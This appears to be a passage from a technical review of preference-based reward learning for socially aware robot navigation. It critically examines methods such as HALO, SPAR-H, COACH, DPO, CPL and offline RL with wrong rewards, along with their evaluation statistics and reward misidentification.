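| GNM | 3 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 3 |
| ViNT | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 1 |

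The average success rate rose from 20 to 44.4 per cent, or 11 more successful runs out of 45. Five of those 11 came from OmniVLA in the passage between desks. The revised paper reports a higher average of 48.9 per cent for the same method, or two more successful runs.

ViNT got worse. It had one fewer successful run, which could be chance, but its collisions also rose from 1.0 to 1.8 per run in the corridor and from 0.8 to 1.2 between the desks. Seneviratne and colleagues suggest that preference training can't repair a policy that already navigates poorly. This explanation is incomplete, because GNM started out about as weak and improved a lot.

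In the corridor and between the desks, the retrained policies sometimes stopped and waited for people to pass, which the team thinks contributed to the gains. SCAND's operators rarely did this, so the policies probably learned it from CHOP's annotators, who often preferred stopping.

### Taking control from the robot

A person supervising a robot can correct it by taking control, and imitation methods train the robot to copy the correction. In *Deployable Vision-driven UAV River Navigation via Human-in-the-loop Preference Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also use the action the person rejected. Their method, SPAR-H, trains a drone to follow a river. At each step, the drone proposes one of 81 combinations of movement and turning, and an overseer either accepts it or substitutes another. Each override becomes a comparison in which the overseer's action is preferred to the drone's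 in that state.

SPAR-H uses these comparisons in two ways. The first adjusts the policy directly, using the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of the policy's probability in place of a reward:

$$P(a_{\text{human}} \succ a_{\text{drone}}) = \frac{\pi(a_{\text{human}})}{\pi(a_{\text{human}}) + \pi(a_{\text{drone}})}$$

If the policy gives its own action a probability of 0.6 and the overseer's action 0.1, the formula predicts only a 14 per cent chance that the overseer's action is preferred. Training raises that figure by shifting probability towards the overseer's action.

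The second method trains a reward model on the same comparisons. The model scores the steps where the overseer did not intervene, and the policy becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to above-average total scores. To keep training stable, the algorithm skips any state where the policy has already changed too much.

The team collected five simulated flights with a weak starting policy. The overseer intervened in 144 of 846 steps. The researchers then trained several methods on these same flights and measured how much new river each resulting policy covered:

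- SPAR-H had the highest average and the least variation between starting positions.
- The direct adjustment alone came second, ahead of two methods that imitated the corrections.
- The reward model alone was stable but brought little improvement.

The test used the same five starting positions as the training flights, so the result gives little indication of how the methods would do elsewhere. The reward model had also already been trained, and the 144 overrides only adjusted it, so the result is no evidence that so few overrides could train one from scratch.

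The team then flew a real drone along 1.7 kilometres of the Wabash River in Indiana, retraining the policy every ten steps. The overseer overrode 23 per cent of the 377 steps and intervened less in the later flights. No flight used an unchanged policy for comparison, so easier stretches of river could also explain the decline.

Overriding a robot requires constant attention and enough skill to drive or fly it. It also mostly catches large errors. The drone's overseer intervened only when an action was unsafe or clearly inefficient. Under the same rule, an overseer wouldn't correct a delivery robot that passed slightly too close to pedestrians, and the data would contain no evidence that people minded.

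### Saying good or bad

People can judge driving that they couldn't do themselves. TAMER, an early method for learning from approval, treats each positive or negative signal as a score for the recent action. It trains a model to predict these scores and picks the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future scores, because it assumes that people already consider an action's consequences when they give feedback.

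*Deep TAMER (2017)* extended the method to images from a video game. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training a program to play bowling. All nine programs matched or beat their trainers' own average scores.

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same score whatever the learner has done before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. Participants rated every step from −50 to 50. The dog walked the route three times, and on the third it always took an acceptable but indirect path. Only its first two walks differed between groups:

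| First two walks | Average rating of the first step on the third walk |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and scolded the dog for the same step when it was not. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that such feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is its long-run value minus the value of what the learner usually does:

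$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose squeezing past a pedestrian is worth 2 points, slowing down 6 and making a wide detour 8. If the robot nearly always squeezes past, slowing down has an advantage of about +4. Once the robot has learned to make the detour, that advantage falls to about −2. TAMER would fit one score to both signals, and could unlearn something it had already got right.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH to use this changing feedback. It makes the robot's last action more likely after praise and less likely after criticism, in proportion to the signal. It does not model what people like. The team used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours.

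Timing is a difficulty for both methods because people typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. The COACH robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it could make 6 to 24 decisions in that time. COACH assigns each signal to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. The right delay depends on the task, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback (2019)* used just over a second.

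*APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) makes more limited use of approval in navigation. Its Jackal robot drives with an ordinary Dynamic Window planner, and the system learns only which settings the planner should use, such as its top speed and its margin around obstacles. A network predicts how a person would rate each available group of settings in the current surroundings, and the robot uses the group with the highest predicted rating. The planner still chooses the movements, so its collision checks remain in place.

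In the physical test, one of the researchers followed the robot through an obstacle course for about 30 minutes and pressed a button whenever it drove badly. The program recorded a label twice a second and counted silence as approval. The average times to complete a course, over five runs each, were:

| Settings | Training course | New course |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed defaults | 143.1 s | 150.5 s |
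| Chosen by similarity to places where a person had intervened | 79.8 s | 86.4 s |
| Chosen by predicted approval | 75.2 s | 83.9 s |

Most of the gain came from having several groups of settings to choose from, which an earlier system had learned from people's interventions. Choosing by predicted approval saved only another 2.5 to 4.6 seconds, about as much as times varied within a single method. Wang and colleagues also found that the system usually failed to learn unless it started with reasonably good settings.

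Counting silence as approval makes the task easy for the person, but a silent person may be inattentive rather than content. Someone who looks away for ten seconds gives 20 labels of approval without meaning to.

An approval and a comparison each give one of two possible answers. An approval is harder to use because its meaning depends on the person's standard, which the robot doesn't know and which can change as the robot improves. A comparison avoids this because the second option provides the standard. If someone prefers a detour to slowing down, that preference should hold regardless of how the robot usually drives.

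Comparisons within a single image leave an unknown constant in that image's rewards. Approval could in principle determine this constant, but only if the person applied the same standard everywhere, and the dog experiment suggests that people don't.

### Choosing between clips during training

Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, asked people to compare longer stretches of driving. Their system, FAPL, trains a robot by trial and error in a simulated crowd:

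1. The researchers drive the simulated robot themselves for 500 short trips, and the robot separately explores as many different situations as it can.
2. The program picks pairs of clips, each about 15 seconds long, whose order the current reward model is least sure about.
3. A person chooses the better clip or expresses no preference. The program fits the rewards with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the sum over each clip as its score.
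4. The program updates the reward of every stored step, and the policy trains on the result.

For FAPL, ten people supplied 1,500 comparisons. Watching the clips took at least 6.25 hours in total, or about 38 minutes per person, if the two clips in each comparison played side by side. CHOP has roughly 750 times as many comparisons, but each FAPL comparison covers 35 actions, and the program aims to select informative ones.

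In tests with ten simulated pedestrians, the FAPL robot spent 2.5 per cent of its time within 0.3 metres of someone. The robot using the best competing method with a hand-written reward spent 17.2 per cent. This measure favours FAPL, because the hand-written reward penalised robots only for coming within 0.2 metres of someone, not for distances between 0.2 and 0.3. Without the demonstrations and the exploration stage, but with the same number of preference comparisons, the FAPL robot spent 4.3 per cent of its time within 0.3 metres of someone.

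A follow-up shows more clearly what the comparisons contribute. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *NaviSTAR*, collected 5,000 comparisons from more than ten people and combined them with a new network for predicting how people in a crowd affect one another. They tested the old and new networks, each with a hand-written reward and with a learned one. Eight people then walked near a real robot and rated its comfort and naturalness on a combined scale from 20 to 100:

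| | Hand-written reward | Reward learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Older network | 80 | 89 |
| New network | 86 | 93 |

The learned reward added 7 to 9 points, and the new network added 4 to 6. The versions with a learned reward also used a different training algorithm, so the reward may not account for all of its gain. In simulation with ten pedestrians, the new network with a hand-written reward scored 99.2 on the team's automatic social score, while the older network with a learned reward scored 95.7. The people who met the robot favored the older network with the learned reward.

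FAPL and NaviSTAR show people clips of the robot's own attempts as it learns, so people see new mistakes that annotators labeling a fixed dataset never would. However, the robot needs an environment in which to make those mistakes, and both methods relied on simulated pedestrians following programmed rules.

A choice between clips doesn't show which moment decided it. If the robot drives well for 14 seconds and then cuts someone off, the reward model needs many other comparisons to learn that the last second made the clip worse.

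### Does the robot need a reward model?

SPAR-H's direct adjustment learns from comparisons without a reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, does the same but measures the policy against a fixed reference policy. It starts from a standard result. Suppose a policy maximises reward but pays a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the reference. The best such policy satisfies

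$$r(s,a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \text{a constant for that state}$$

The constant cancels when we compare two actions in the same state. Substituting the remaining terms into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the two policies, so the program can train the robot's policy directly on the comparisons.

A DPO version performed poorly in the drone experiment. Wang and colleagues suspected that the reference policy made the updates too cautious, but didn't test this. Suppose the reference brakes 1 per cent of the time and drives on 99 per cent, and training moves the policy to 20 and 80 per cent. With β at 1, the formula predicts that people prefer braking 96 per cent of the time, so the loss is close to zero even though the robot still drives on in four cases out of five. Wang and colleagues also replaced the reference with the latest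 policy at regular intervals, which should have reduced the problem.

*Contrastive preference learning* (CPL) applies the idea to whole stretches of behaviour. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) assume that people compare clips by total advantage, measured against the best possible policy, rather than by total reward. Suppose a reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and neither of two clips reaches the goal. Both earn zero, even if one robot drives towards the goal and the other drives away, but people would still prefer the first.

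If that policy also keeps its choices as varied as it can, its advantages and its probabilities are directly related:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The weight α sets how much variety counts. The method replaces the advantages in the preference formula with these logarithms and fits the policy to people's choices. With unlimited comparisons that follow the assumed model, it recovers the best policy.

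CPL extends to rankings through the Plackett-Luce model. For a ranking of single actions, such as HALO's, the formula becomes

$$P(a_1 \succ \dots \succ a_n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_j \mid s)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{k=j}^{n} \pi(a_k \mid s)^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose a policy slows down with probability 0.5, turns slightly left with probability 0.3 and turns hard right with probability 0.1. If α is 1, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.5/0.9 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.417. The unknown constant for each image disappears because a policy's probabilities must add up to one.

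But probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 also give 0.417, so the policy could put the remaining 91 per cent on actions that nobody ranked without changing the loss. Hejna and colleagues recognise that this problem arises when data is limited, and offer versions with extra terms that keep the policy closer to the recorded behaviour.

In simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images, CPL matched earlier methods that used reinforcement learning, while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it did better on five of six tasks. For navigation, He, Liu and colleagues (*From Imitation to Alignment*) trained a sidewalk robot on recorded drives and then on a small number of human interventions, without a reward model. The second stage cut the intervention rate by 40 per cent.

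Designers lose some flexibility, however, without a separate score. HALO's planner can combine the learned score with a destination, but a policy trained directly on the same rankings would need the destination during training. Designers can also change the weight of a learned score in a planner without retraining, or use the score to label new drives for a different robot. A policy's probabilities can also rank actions, but they already depend on the destination and the behavior of the policy it started from.

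CHOP comes closest to testing whether a reward model helps in navigation. Compared with the policies before training, copying the winning path reduced near-collisions by an average of 49.7 per cent, and training with the reward model reduced them by 53.1 per cent. On the real robot, the revised results correspond to 22 successful runs out of 45 for copying and 25 for the reward model, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in collisions and interventions was larger, with a reduction of 46.4 per cent for copying and 80.1 per cent for the reward model. But the reward model learned from every pair, while copying used only the winner, so the extra benefit might come from information about the losing paths rather than from the reward model itself. Training a policy on all the pairs with DPO or CPL would help separate these explanations, but Seneviratne and colleagues did not do this.

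## Do robots drive better, and is the learned reward the reason?

Seneviratne and colleagues tested HALO on a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot that they had not used to collect training data. It drove three unfamiliar routes with pedestrians: an outdoor route with a crosswalk, a pavement in low light, and an indoor hallway with glass walls. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal without a collision. The table shows successes out of ten runs:

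| Method | Crosswalk | Low light | Glass hallway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with lidar | 8 | 10 | 0 | 18 of 30 |
| Planner with HALO's score, no lidar | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 of 30 |
| VANP | 6 | 6 | – | 12 of 20 |
| Hand-written reward, TD3+BC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| HALO, TD3+BC | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 of 30 |
| Hand-written reward, IQL | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 30 |
| HALO, IQL | 8 | 9 | 8 | 25 of 30 |

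VANP is an earlier learned system that steers from camera images. The team reports no result for it in the hallway.

HALO with IQL had the most successes overall, but the lidar planner did about as well outdoors, succeeding in 18 of 20 runs to HALO's 17. HALO's lead over the planner comes entirely from the hallway, where the lidar failed to detect the glass.

### Where the headline figures come from

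The paper's abstract reports that its method improves on other camera-based methods by at least 33.3 per cent in success rate, 12.9 per cent in path length and 26.6 per cent in Fréchet distance. The *Fréchet distance* measures how far the robot's path strays from a human driver's. It is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, with neither turning back.

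All three figures come from the crosswalk route and compare HALO with VANP:

| Measure | VANP | HALO with IQL | HALO in the planner | Headline gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | **80%** | 70% | 33.3% |
| Path length ÷ human's | 1.205 | **1.049** | 1.212 | 12.9% |
| Fréchet distance | 1.216 m | 1.140 m | **0.892 m** | 26.6% |

The IQL policy achieved the first two gains and the planner achieved the third, so no single version of HALO achieved all three. The IQL policy improved Fréchet distance by 6.3 per cent. The planner's success rate was 16.7 per cent higher than VANP's, and its paths were slightly longer.

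The path lengths are also hard to interpret, because the team averaged them over failed runs as well as successful ones. The paper counts shorter paths as better, so a robot can score well by crashing early. On the low-light route, the TD3+BC policy with the hand-written reward had the best path length, 0.213, but never reached the goal.

The same effect can reverse a closer comparison. Suppose one robot reaches the goal eight times with a path length of 1.2 and crashes twice after 35 per cent of the route. Its average path length is 1.03, so it looks better than a robot that reaches the goal all ten times with a path length of 1.1.

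Failures distort the Fréchet distance in the other direction. It can't be smaller than the distance between the end points of the two paths, so a robot that stops ten metres short scores at least ten metres, even if it drove well until then. Reporting the success rate alongside averages over only the successful runs would separate driving style from reliability.

### What ten runs can show

The 33.3 per cent gain in success comes from two extra successes, eight in ten runs instead of six. Two equally reliable systems with 14 successes between them, in ten runs each, would differ by at least two successes about 63 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 44 to 97 per cent for eight successes in ten and 26 to 88 per cent for six. The team would have needed about 80 runs of each method to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between 80 and 60 per cent.

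The differences between the two rewards are larger. With IQL, HALO's reward led to 8 successes at the crosswalk and the hand-written reward to 5, a gap that could easily be chance. The counts were 9 to 1 in low light and 8 to 0 in the hallway. Equally reliable policies would produce a gap as large as either of these only about once in a thousand experiments.

However, ten runs on one route measure reliability on that route, and the tests covered only three routes. The runs also measure one trained policy, and different saved versions of HALO drove well in different places. The team doesn't report how it chose the version for these tests or whether the same one drove all three routes.

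It is also unclear whether the robot was more considerate. Seneviratne and colleagues describe the HALO planner as more socially aware on the low-light route because it stayed well away from pedestrians. Its path there had a Fréchet distance of 1.573 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.678 metres for the lidar planner. Either the human driver passed closer to people than the team considers polite, or HALO's detours were larger than necessary. The team didn't report distances to pedestrians or ask pedestrians what they thought.

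### What changed along with the reward

The two IQL policies differ in their rewards, so the reward almost certainly affected the results. But the experiment can't show whether HALO's reward taught the policy to drive well or the hand-written reward damaged a policy that would have driven well anyway.

The second explanation is possible because IQL copies recorded actions and uses the reward only to weight them. If the reward has little effect on the weights, the result is close to behaviour cloning, which Karnan and colleagues found worked well on SCAND. A badly scaled reward can put most of the weight on a few unrepresentative actions.

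A policy trained with no reward would help to separate these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one. The policies that the paper refers to as "behavior cloning" are the TD3+BC policies, which do use a reward.

The planner gives more direct evidence about HALO's score because it does not copy recorded drives. When HALO's score replaced the lidar obstacle cost, the planner succeeded in 18 of 30 runs, the same total as with lidar. It did worse in low light and better in the hallway. A score from a single camera therefore seems to contain information about obstacles. It is unclear how much, because the team did not test the planner with both lidar and HALO removed, and some of the 18 runs might have succeeded on the goal terms alone.

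### Preferences written by a program

The experiments with SPLC, the system from Chen and colleagues that labels its own comparisons, include far more tests. The choice of reward mattered a lot with CQL but hardly at all with IQL, where all four rewards led to success rates above 92 per cent.

The training data came from a simulation in which six pedestrians cross a circle four metres in radius. It contains 500,000 steps, and 76.2 per cent of the recorded trips succeeded. All four IQL policies drove much better than the recordings, whichever reward they were trained on. One would expect this if the data and the algorithm accounted for most of the improvement.

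SPLC's own reward comes from 2,000 pairs of clips, each 15 steps long. A program compares the clips in each pair:

1. If only one clip contains a collision, the other wins, with a label of 0.9. The reward model learns to predict a 90 per cent preference for it.
2. Otherwise, the clip that gains more distance towards the goal wins, with a label of about 0.7.
3. The program adjusts the second label by the share of time the robot spent too close to a pedestrian. The adjustment is

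$$\alpha = 0.1\,\tanh\left(\frac{\mu_0-\mu_1}{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\min}}\right)$$

where μ₀ and μ₁ are those shares for the two clips, and the denominator is the range across the dataset.

The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so α stays between −0.076 and 0.076. The winner's label therefore stays between 0.62 and 0.78, and closeness to people can never reverse a preference. A clip in which the robot crowds a pedestrian throughout still beats one in which it keeps its distance, if the robot gains one more centimetre in the first clip.

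Choosing the values for these labels is a design decision, like choosing the collision penalty in an ordinary reward, even though Chen and colleagues present the labels as a way to avoid designing a reward by hand. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 2.2 points between the clips' total scores, and labels from 0.62 to 0.78 correspond to gaps of 0.5 to 1.2 points. A social rule that the program doesn't check, such as not cutting through a conversation, has no effect on the labels.

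The learned reward still has some advantages over a formula. The designer only has to judge whole clips, and the network learns how much each step contributed. Putting collisions strictly before progress also avoids having to decide how many metres of progress would offset a collision. But the labels don't record how much more progress one clip made than another, so an extra centimetre counts the same as an extra metre.

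The SPLC reward also had an advantage over the reward learned from human preferences, because the tests measured much the same things as the labelling rules. Success required reaching the goal without a collision. A person comparing clips might care about comfort or predictability, which the results table doesn't report. With TD3+BC, the reward from human preferences led to slightly fewer collisions than SPLC (7.0 against 7.4 per cent) but a much lower success rate, because the robot ran out of time in 30.8 per cent of tests.

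Some of the differences with CQL are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test cases. But 500 tests of one policy don't show how much the result would vary with retraining, and Chen and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The hand-written reward's low score with CQL could be due to the reward itself, an unsuitable setting or an unlucky training run. They also tested SPLC on a real TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot, which reached its goal past five pedestrians, but they give no success rate for the real robot.

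### Good policies from worthless rewards

If four different rewards lead to similar driving, a meaningless reward might do so too. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, tested this on standard datasets for offline reinforcement learning. They replaced every reward with zero, or with the average reward in the dataset, and the trained policies often did as well as before. The fuller version by Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, lists results for 17 datasets, including these:

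| Simulated task and data | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, medium skill | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Running "cheetah", expert | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 |

In 12 of the 17 tasks, using an uninformative reward reduced performance by less than the 20 per cent threshold that Shin and colleagues had set. A new reward-learning method could therefore score well on those 12 without learning anything about the task.

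The algorithm behind these figures, advantage-weighted regression, weights recorded actions much as IQL does. When every reward is zero, no action looks better than another, so all the weights are equal and the algorithm becomes behaviour cloning, which is enough to perform well on expert data.

In the mazes, by contrast, the learned reward is clearly the reason for the robot's behaviour. The recorded robot travels between random places, so copying it produces more wandering, and only the reward indicates which place is the goal. In a small study with the medium maze, six people taught the robot a goal by comparing pairs of clips, and the resulting policy scored 122.6, close to the 134.6 achieved with the true reward. Shin and colleagues also used preferences to teach the robot to circle an open maze anticlockwise, although no recording contained a full circuit.

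### The survival instinct

Cloning can't explain every success, because some policies trained with wrong rewards did much better than a clone. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The study used three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, a random number for each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

Their explanation starts from pessimism. An algorithm that assumes the worst about unrecorded actions has a reason to avoid them that doesn't depend on the reward. It also has to look ahead, because a recorded action can lead to a place from which every continuation is unrecorded. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

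$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the recorded states and actions}$$

where r̃ is the reward in the data, right or wrong, and V is the policy's expected return under it.

Their theorem has two main conditions. The algorithm must be pessimistic enough, and the data must have a *positive bias*. Positive bias means that any policy that solves the problem above for any of the wrong rewards under consideration is also nearly optimal under the true reward. If both conditions hold and the data include what an optimal policy would do, the learned policy is close to optimal and seldom leaves the recorded states. The remaining error shrinks as the dataset and the degree of pessimism grow.

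For example, in a small grid world, a robot has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. Of the 500 recorded attempts, 100 follow the best route to the key and stay there until time runs out. The other 400 touch the lava, which ends the recording. A robot trained by behaviour cloning copies the majority and goes into the lava.

The pessimistic algorithm subtracts a penalty of β/√n for an action recorded n times and assigns the lowest possible value to anything unrecorded. Suppose that every reward is zero, β is 1 and the bad attempts reach the lava on the fifth step:

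- The route to the key has 20 penalties of about 0.1, for a total of −2.
- The route to the lava has five penalties of about 0.05. After that there are no data, so the algorithm assigns its minimum value for the remaining 15 steps, which is −16.

The algorithm picks the key without any information about keys or lava. Reversing the true reward changes these totals by only about a point, which isn't enough to alter the choice. Li and colleagues found that the algorithm reached the key with the true reward and with all three wrong ones.

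Larger experiments gave mixed results. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms, including IQL and ATAC, which is designed to be pessimistic. The table gives some of their scores, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. In the simulations shown, a recording ends when the robot falls, so longer recordings are usually better. Li and colleagues removed the falls from the data when they used wrong rewards, and the fifth column shows the effect of removing the falls when the reward is the true one.

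| Data | Cloning | Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 53.3 | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| | | IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Hopper, mixed skill | 26.7 | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| | | IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Walker, expert | 108.3 | IQL | 110.9 | 111.0 | 108.4 | 103.0 | 108.3 |

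With medium-skill data, ATAC did better with any of the wrong rewards than with the true one. The reward matters more with the mixed-skill data, because they contain many ways to stay upright and survival alone no longer leads to good running. With the walker, IQL reached expert level whatever the reward, because the data contain only expert behaviour.

For each reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of each algorithm and kept the one that performed best on the real task. Someone without the right reward could not choose settings this way, so the scores for wrong rewards are somewhat too high.

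### When bad drives end early

HALO's data resemble the grid world's in that good trajectories tend to be long and bad ones short. The SCAND recordings are long and nearly all successful, while about 100 of the team's own drives stop just before something goes wrong. In the grid world, this pattern allowed the pessimistic algorithm to ignore its reward.

Whether a policy benefits from this pattern depends on how the program treats the end of a recording. Suppose every step earns +1, γ is 0.99, and the program counts no reward after the recording ends. A state with 20 recorded steps left is worth 18, and one with 200 steps left is worth 87, so the policy learns to avoid the drives that were cut short. If every step earns −1, the values are −18 and −87, so heading for the collision has the higher value.

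Both rewards in the HALO experiment are probably negative for most of a drive, because each metre to the goal subtracts a fifth of a point at every step. Ten metres from the goal, HALO's score would have to exceed 10 to make the total positive. The paper doesn't specify whether the team treated the cut-off points as final or as interruptions. If the team treated them as final, the early endings would therefore have encouraged unsafe driving under either reward, and HALO's score would have had to outweigh that effect. If it treated them as interruptions, the value of the last state would depend on what the network had learned from similar images.

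This detail can matter more than the reward. In the mixed-skill hopper data, removing the falls reduced IQL's score with the true reward from 61.0 to 6.1, about as low as with the wrong rewards. Li and colleagues suspect that training became unstable without clear endings.

There are other reasons to doubt that the survival instinct explains HALO's results:

- IQL is not explicitly pessimistic. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, it benefited less reliably from the instinct than ATAC did.
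- The theorem needs data in which staying on recorded ground is enough. HALO's robot also has to reach a particular goal, and the SCAND drivers went to many different places, much like the robot in the mazes.
- The short drives put dangerous approaches into the data, so a policy can stay within the recordings and still head for a wall. Li and colleagues obtained fairly safe policies on several simulated tasks by deleting unsafe steps before training.
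- They tested no datasets with camera images. Almost every image a robot meets is new, so whether it counts as "recorded" depends on which images the network treats as alike.

The policy trained with the hand-written reward succeeded only 6 times in 30, which is evidence against the strongest version of this explanation, that the data were enough for IQL to drive well whatever the reward. But the data could still have been enough with a harmless reward.

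### The missing control

Li and colleagues recommend training every offline method with deliberately wrong rewards as well as the intended one. For HALO, this would mean keeping the recordings, the IQL settings and the routes unchanged and replacing only the reward. The original policy succeeded in 25 of 30 runs, and each replacement would test a different explanation for that:

| Reward | What a similar success rate would suggest |
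|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Copying the recordings is enough |
| Goal and heading terms only | HALO's score adds little to the hand-written terms |
| HALO's scores shuffled between images | The range of the scores matters, but not which image gets which score |
| HALO's scores with the sign reversed | The policy hardly depends on HALO's score |

The zero reward is the most informative because it turns IQL into behaviour cloning, which would supply the reward-free policy that the experiment lacks. If that policy succeeded about 25 times, the hand-written reward lowered the success rate and HALO's did not. If it succeeded only about 6 times, HALO's reward caused the improvement. Shin and colleagues' maze results suggest that the answer could depend on how the policy learns about goals. When a later point on each recorded drive is used as the goal, as in ReViND, a robot can learn to head for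 a destination by copying alone.

Li and colleagues also propose a number for how much the data help:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{reversed}})}$$

J\* is the best achievable performance, and the other terms are the results with wrong rewards. If the best policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the worst of the three wrong rewards gives 80 per cent success, the bias is 9. If the worst gives 10 per cent, the bias is about 1.1, and the reward matters a great deal.

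If the bias were high, the team couldn't tell from these routes whether HALO's reward is right or wrong. They would need routes where the recordings show several ways of driving and people clearly prefer one.

Testing the reward model on held-out rankings takes fewer resources than these experiments but can't replace them. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) compared such offline scores with the success of real robots trained by reinforcement learning to handle objects, across 15 combinations of reward and task. The offline scores identified a clearly broken reward, but a better score did not reliably mean a better reward for training.

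A control experiment for the planner would need no training. The team could set HALO's score to zero, or shuffle it among the 25 candidate actions, and drive the same three routes again.

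## How can a reward fit the preferences and still be wrong?

A reward model can predict nearly every comparison in a test set and still reward the wrong thing, so that a policy trained on its scores does badly by the standard that produced those comparisons. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem *reward misidentification*.

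A common cause is that something irrelevant in the recordings nearly always accompanies what people care about. A reward can also go wrong because the model lacks information that people used or misrepresents how they choose, or because people disagree with one another.

### Still water in a glass

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a set of six small tasks built around such coincidences. In three of them, a simulated agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. An agent that heads straight for the goal stops only there, so in most good recordings the water is still only when the agent has reached the goal.

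Suppose that each recording lasts 20 steps. One reward gives a point for every step at the goal, and another gives a point for every step with still water:

| Behaviour | Points for being at the goal | Points for still water |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal after 8 steps and stays | 12 | 12 |
| Reaches the goal after 14 steps and stays | 6 | 6 |
| Never leaves its starting square | 0 | 20 |

The two rewards are equal in the first two rows, so comparing recordings like these can't distinguish them. But under the reward for still water, the robot's best plan is never to set off.

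The other tasks use coincidences of position and colour. During training, for example, the correct door is usually in the upper wall, or the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow. During testing, the door can be in any wall and the key can be any colour.

Chen and colleagues limited poor recordings to 10 per cent of the data because real-world failures are costly and rare in datasets. SCAND has the same imbalance, and it could contain similar coincidences. If the pavements on a campus are pale and the grass is dark, a reward for pale ground fits the drives as well as a reward for pavement does. But when a shadow darkens the pavement, the reward for pale ground wrongly gives it a lower score.

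### What high accuracy can hide

Tien and colleagues measured how far accuracy and behaviour can diverge. Their three simulated robot tasks were reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on a known reward, then replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones to get runs of varying quality. They used the known reward to label the better run in every pair, which gave 52,326 labelled pairs from 324 runs.

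They then trained a reward model on the pairs and a policy on the reward model:

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the failing policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. The failure therefore came from the learned reward, not from the policy training.

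In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so moving it toward the back of the head usually brought it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward movement in that direction. It correctly scored feeding above spilling, but it gave an even higher score to a spoon behind the person's head.

A robot could make the same mistake with pedestrians. If operators always pass people on the right, moving right and moving away from people look the same in the data. In Seneviratne and colleagues' published images, HALO's policies favored passing pedestrians on the right, which the team describes as consistent with social norms. A reward for keeping right regardless of where people are would look the same in those images. Scenes with someone standing on the far right would distinguish the two explanations.

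Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse in the reaching task. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort, but the model also received the angles and speeds of the joints. Good runs happened to contain slightly more fast movement, so the model rewarded speed, and the trained arm folded up and spun. Performance improved almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the position of the spoon, which the true reward depends on.

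Irrelevant inputs are much harder to remove from a camera image because no single number in HALO's description of the image stands for "shadow" or "pavement".

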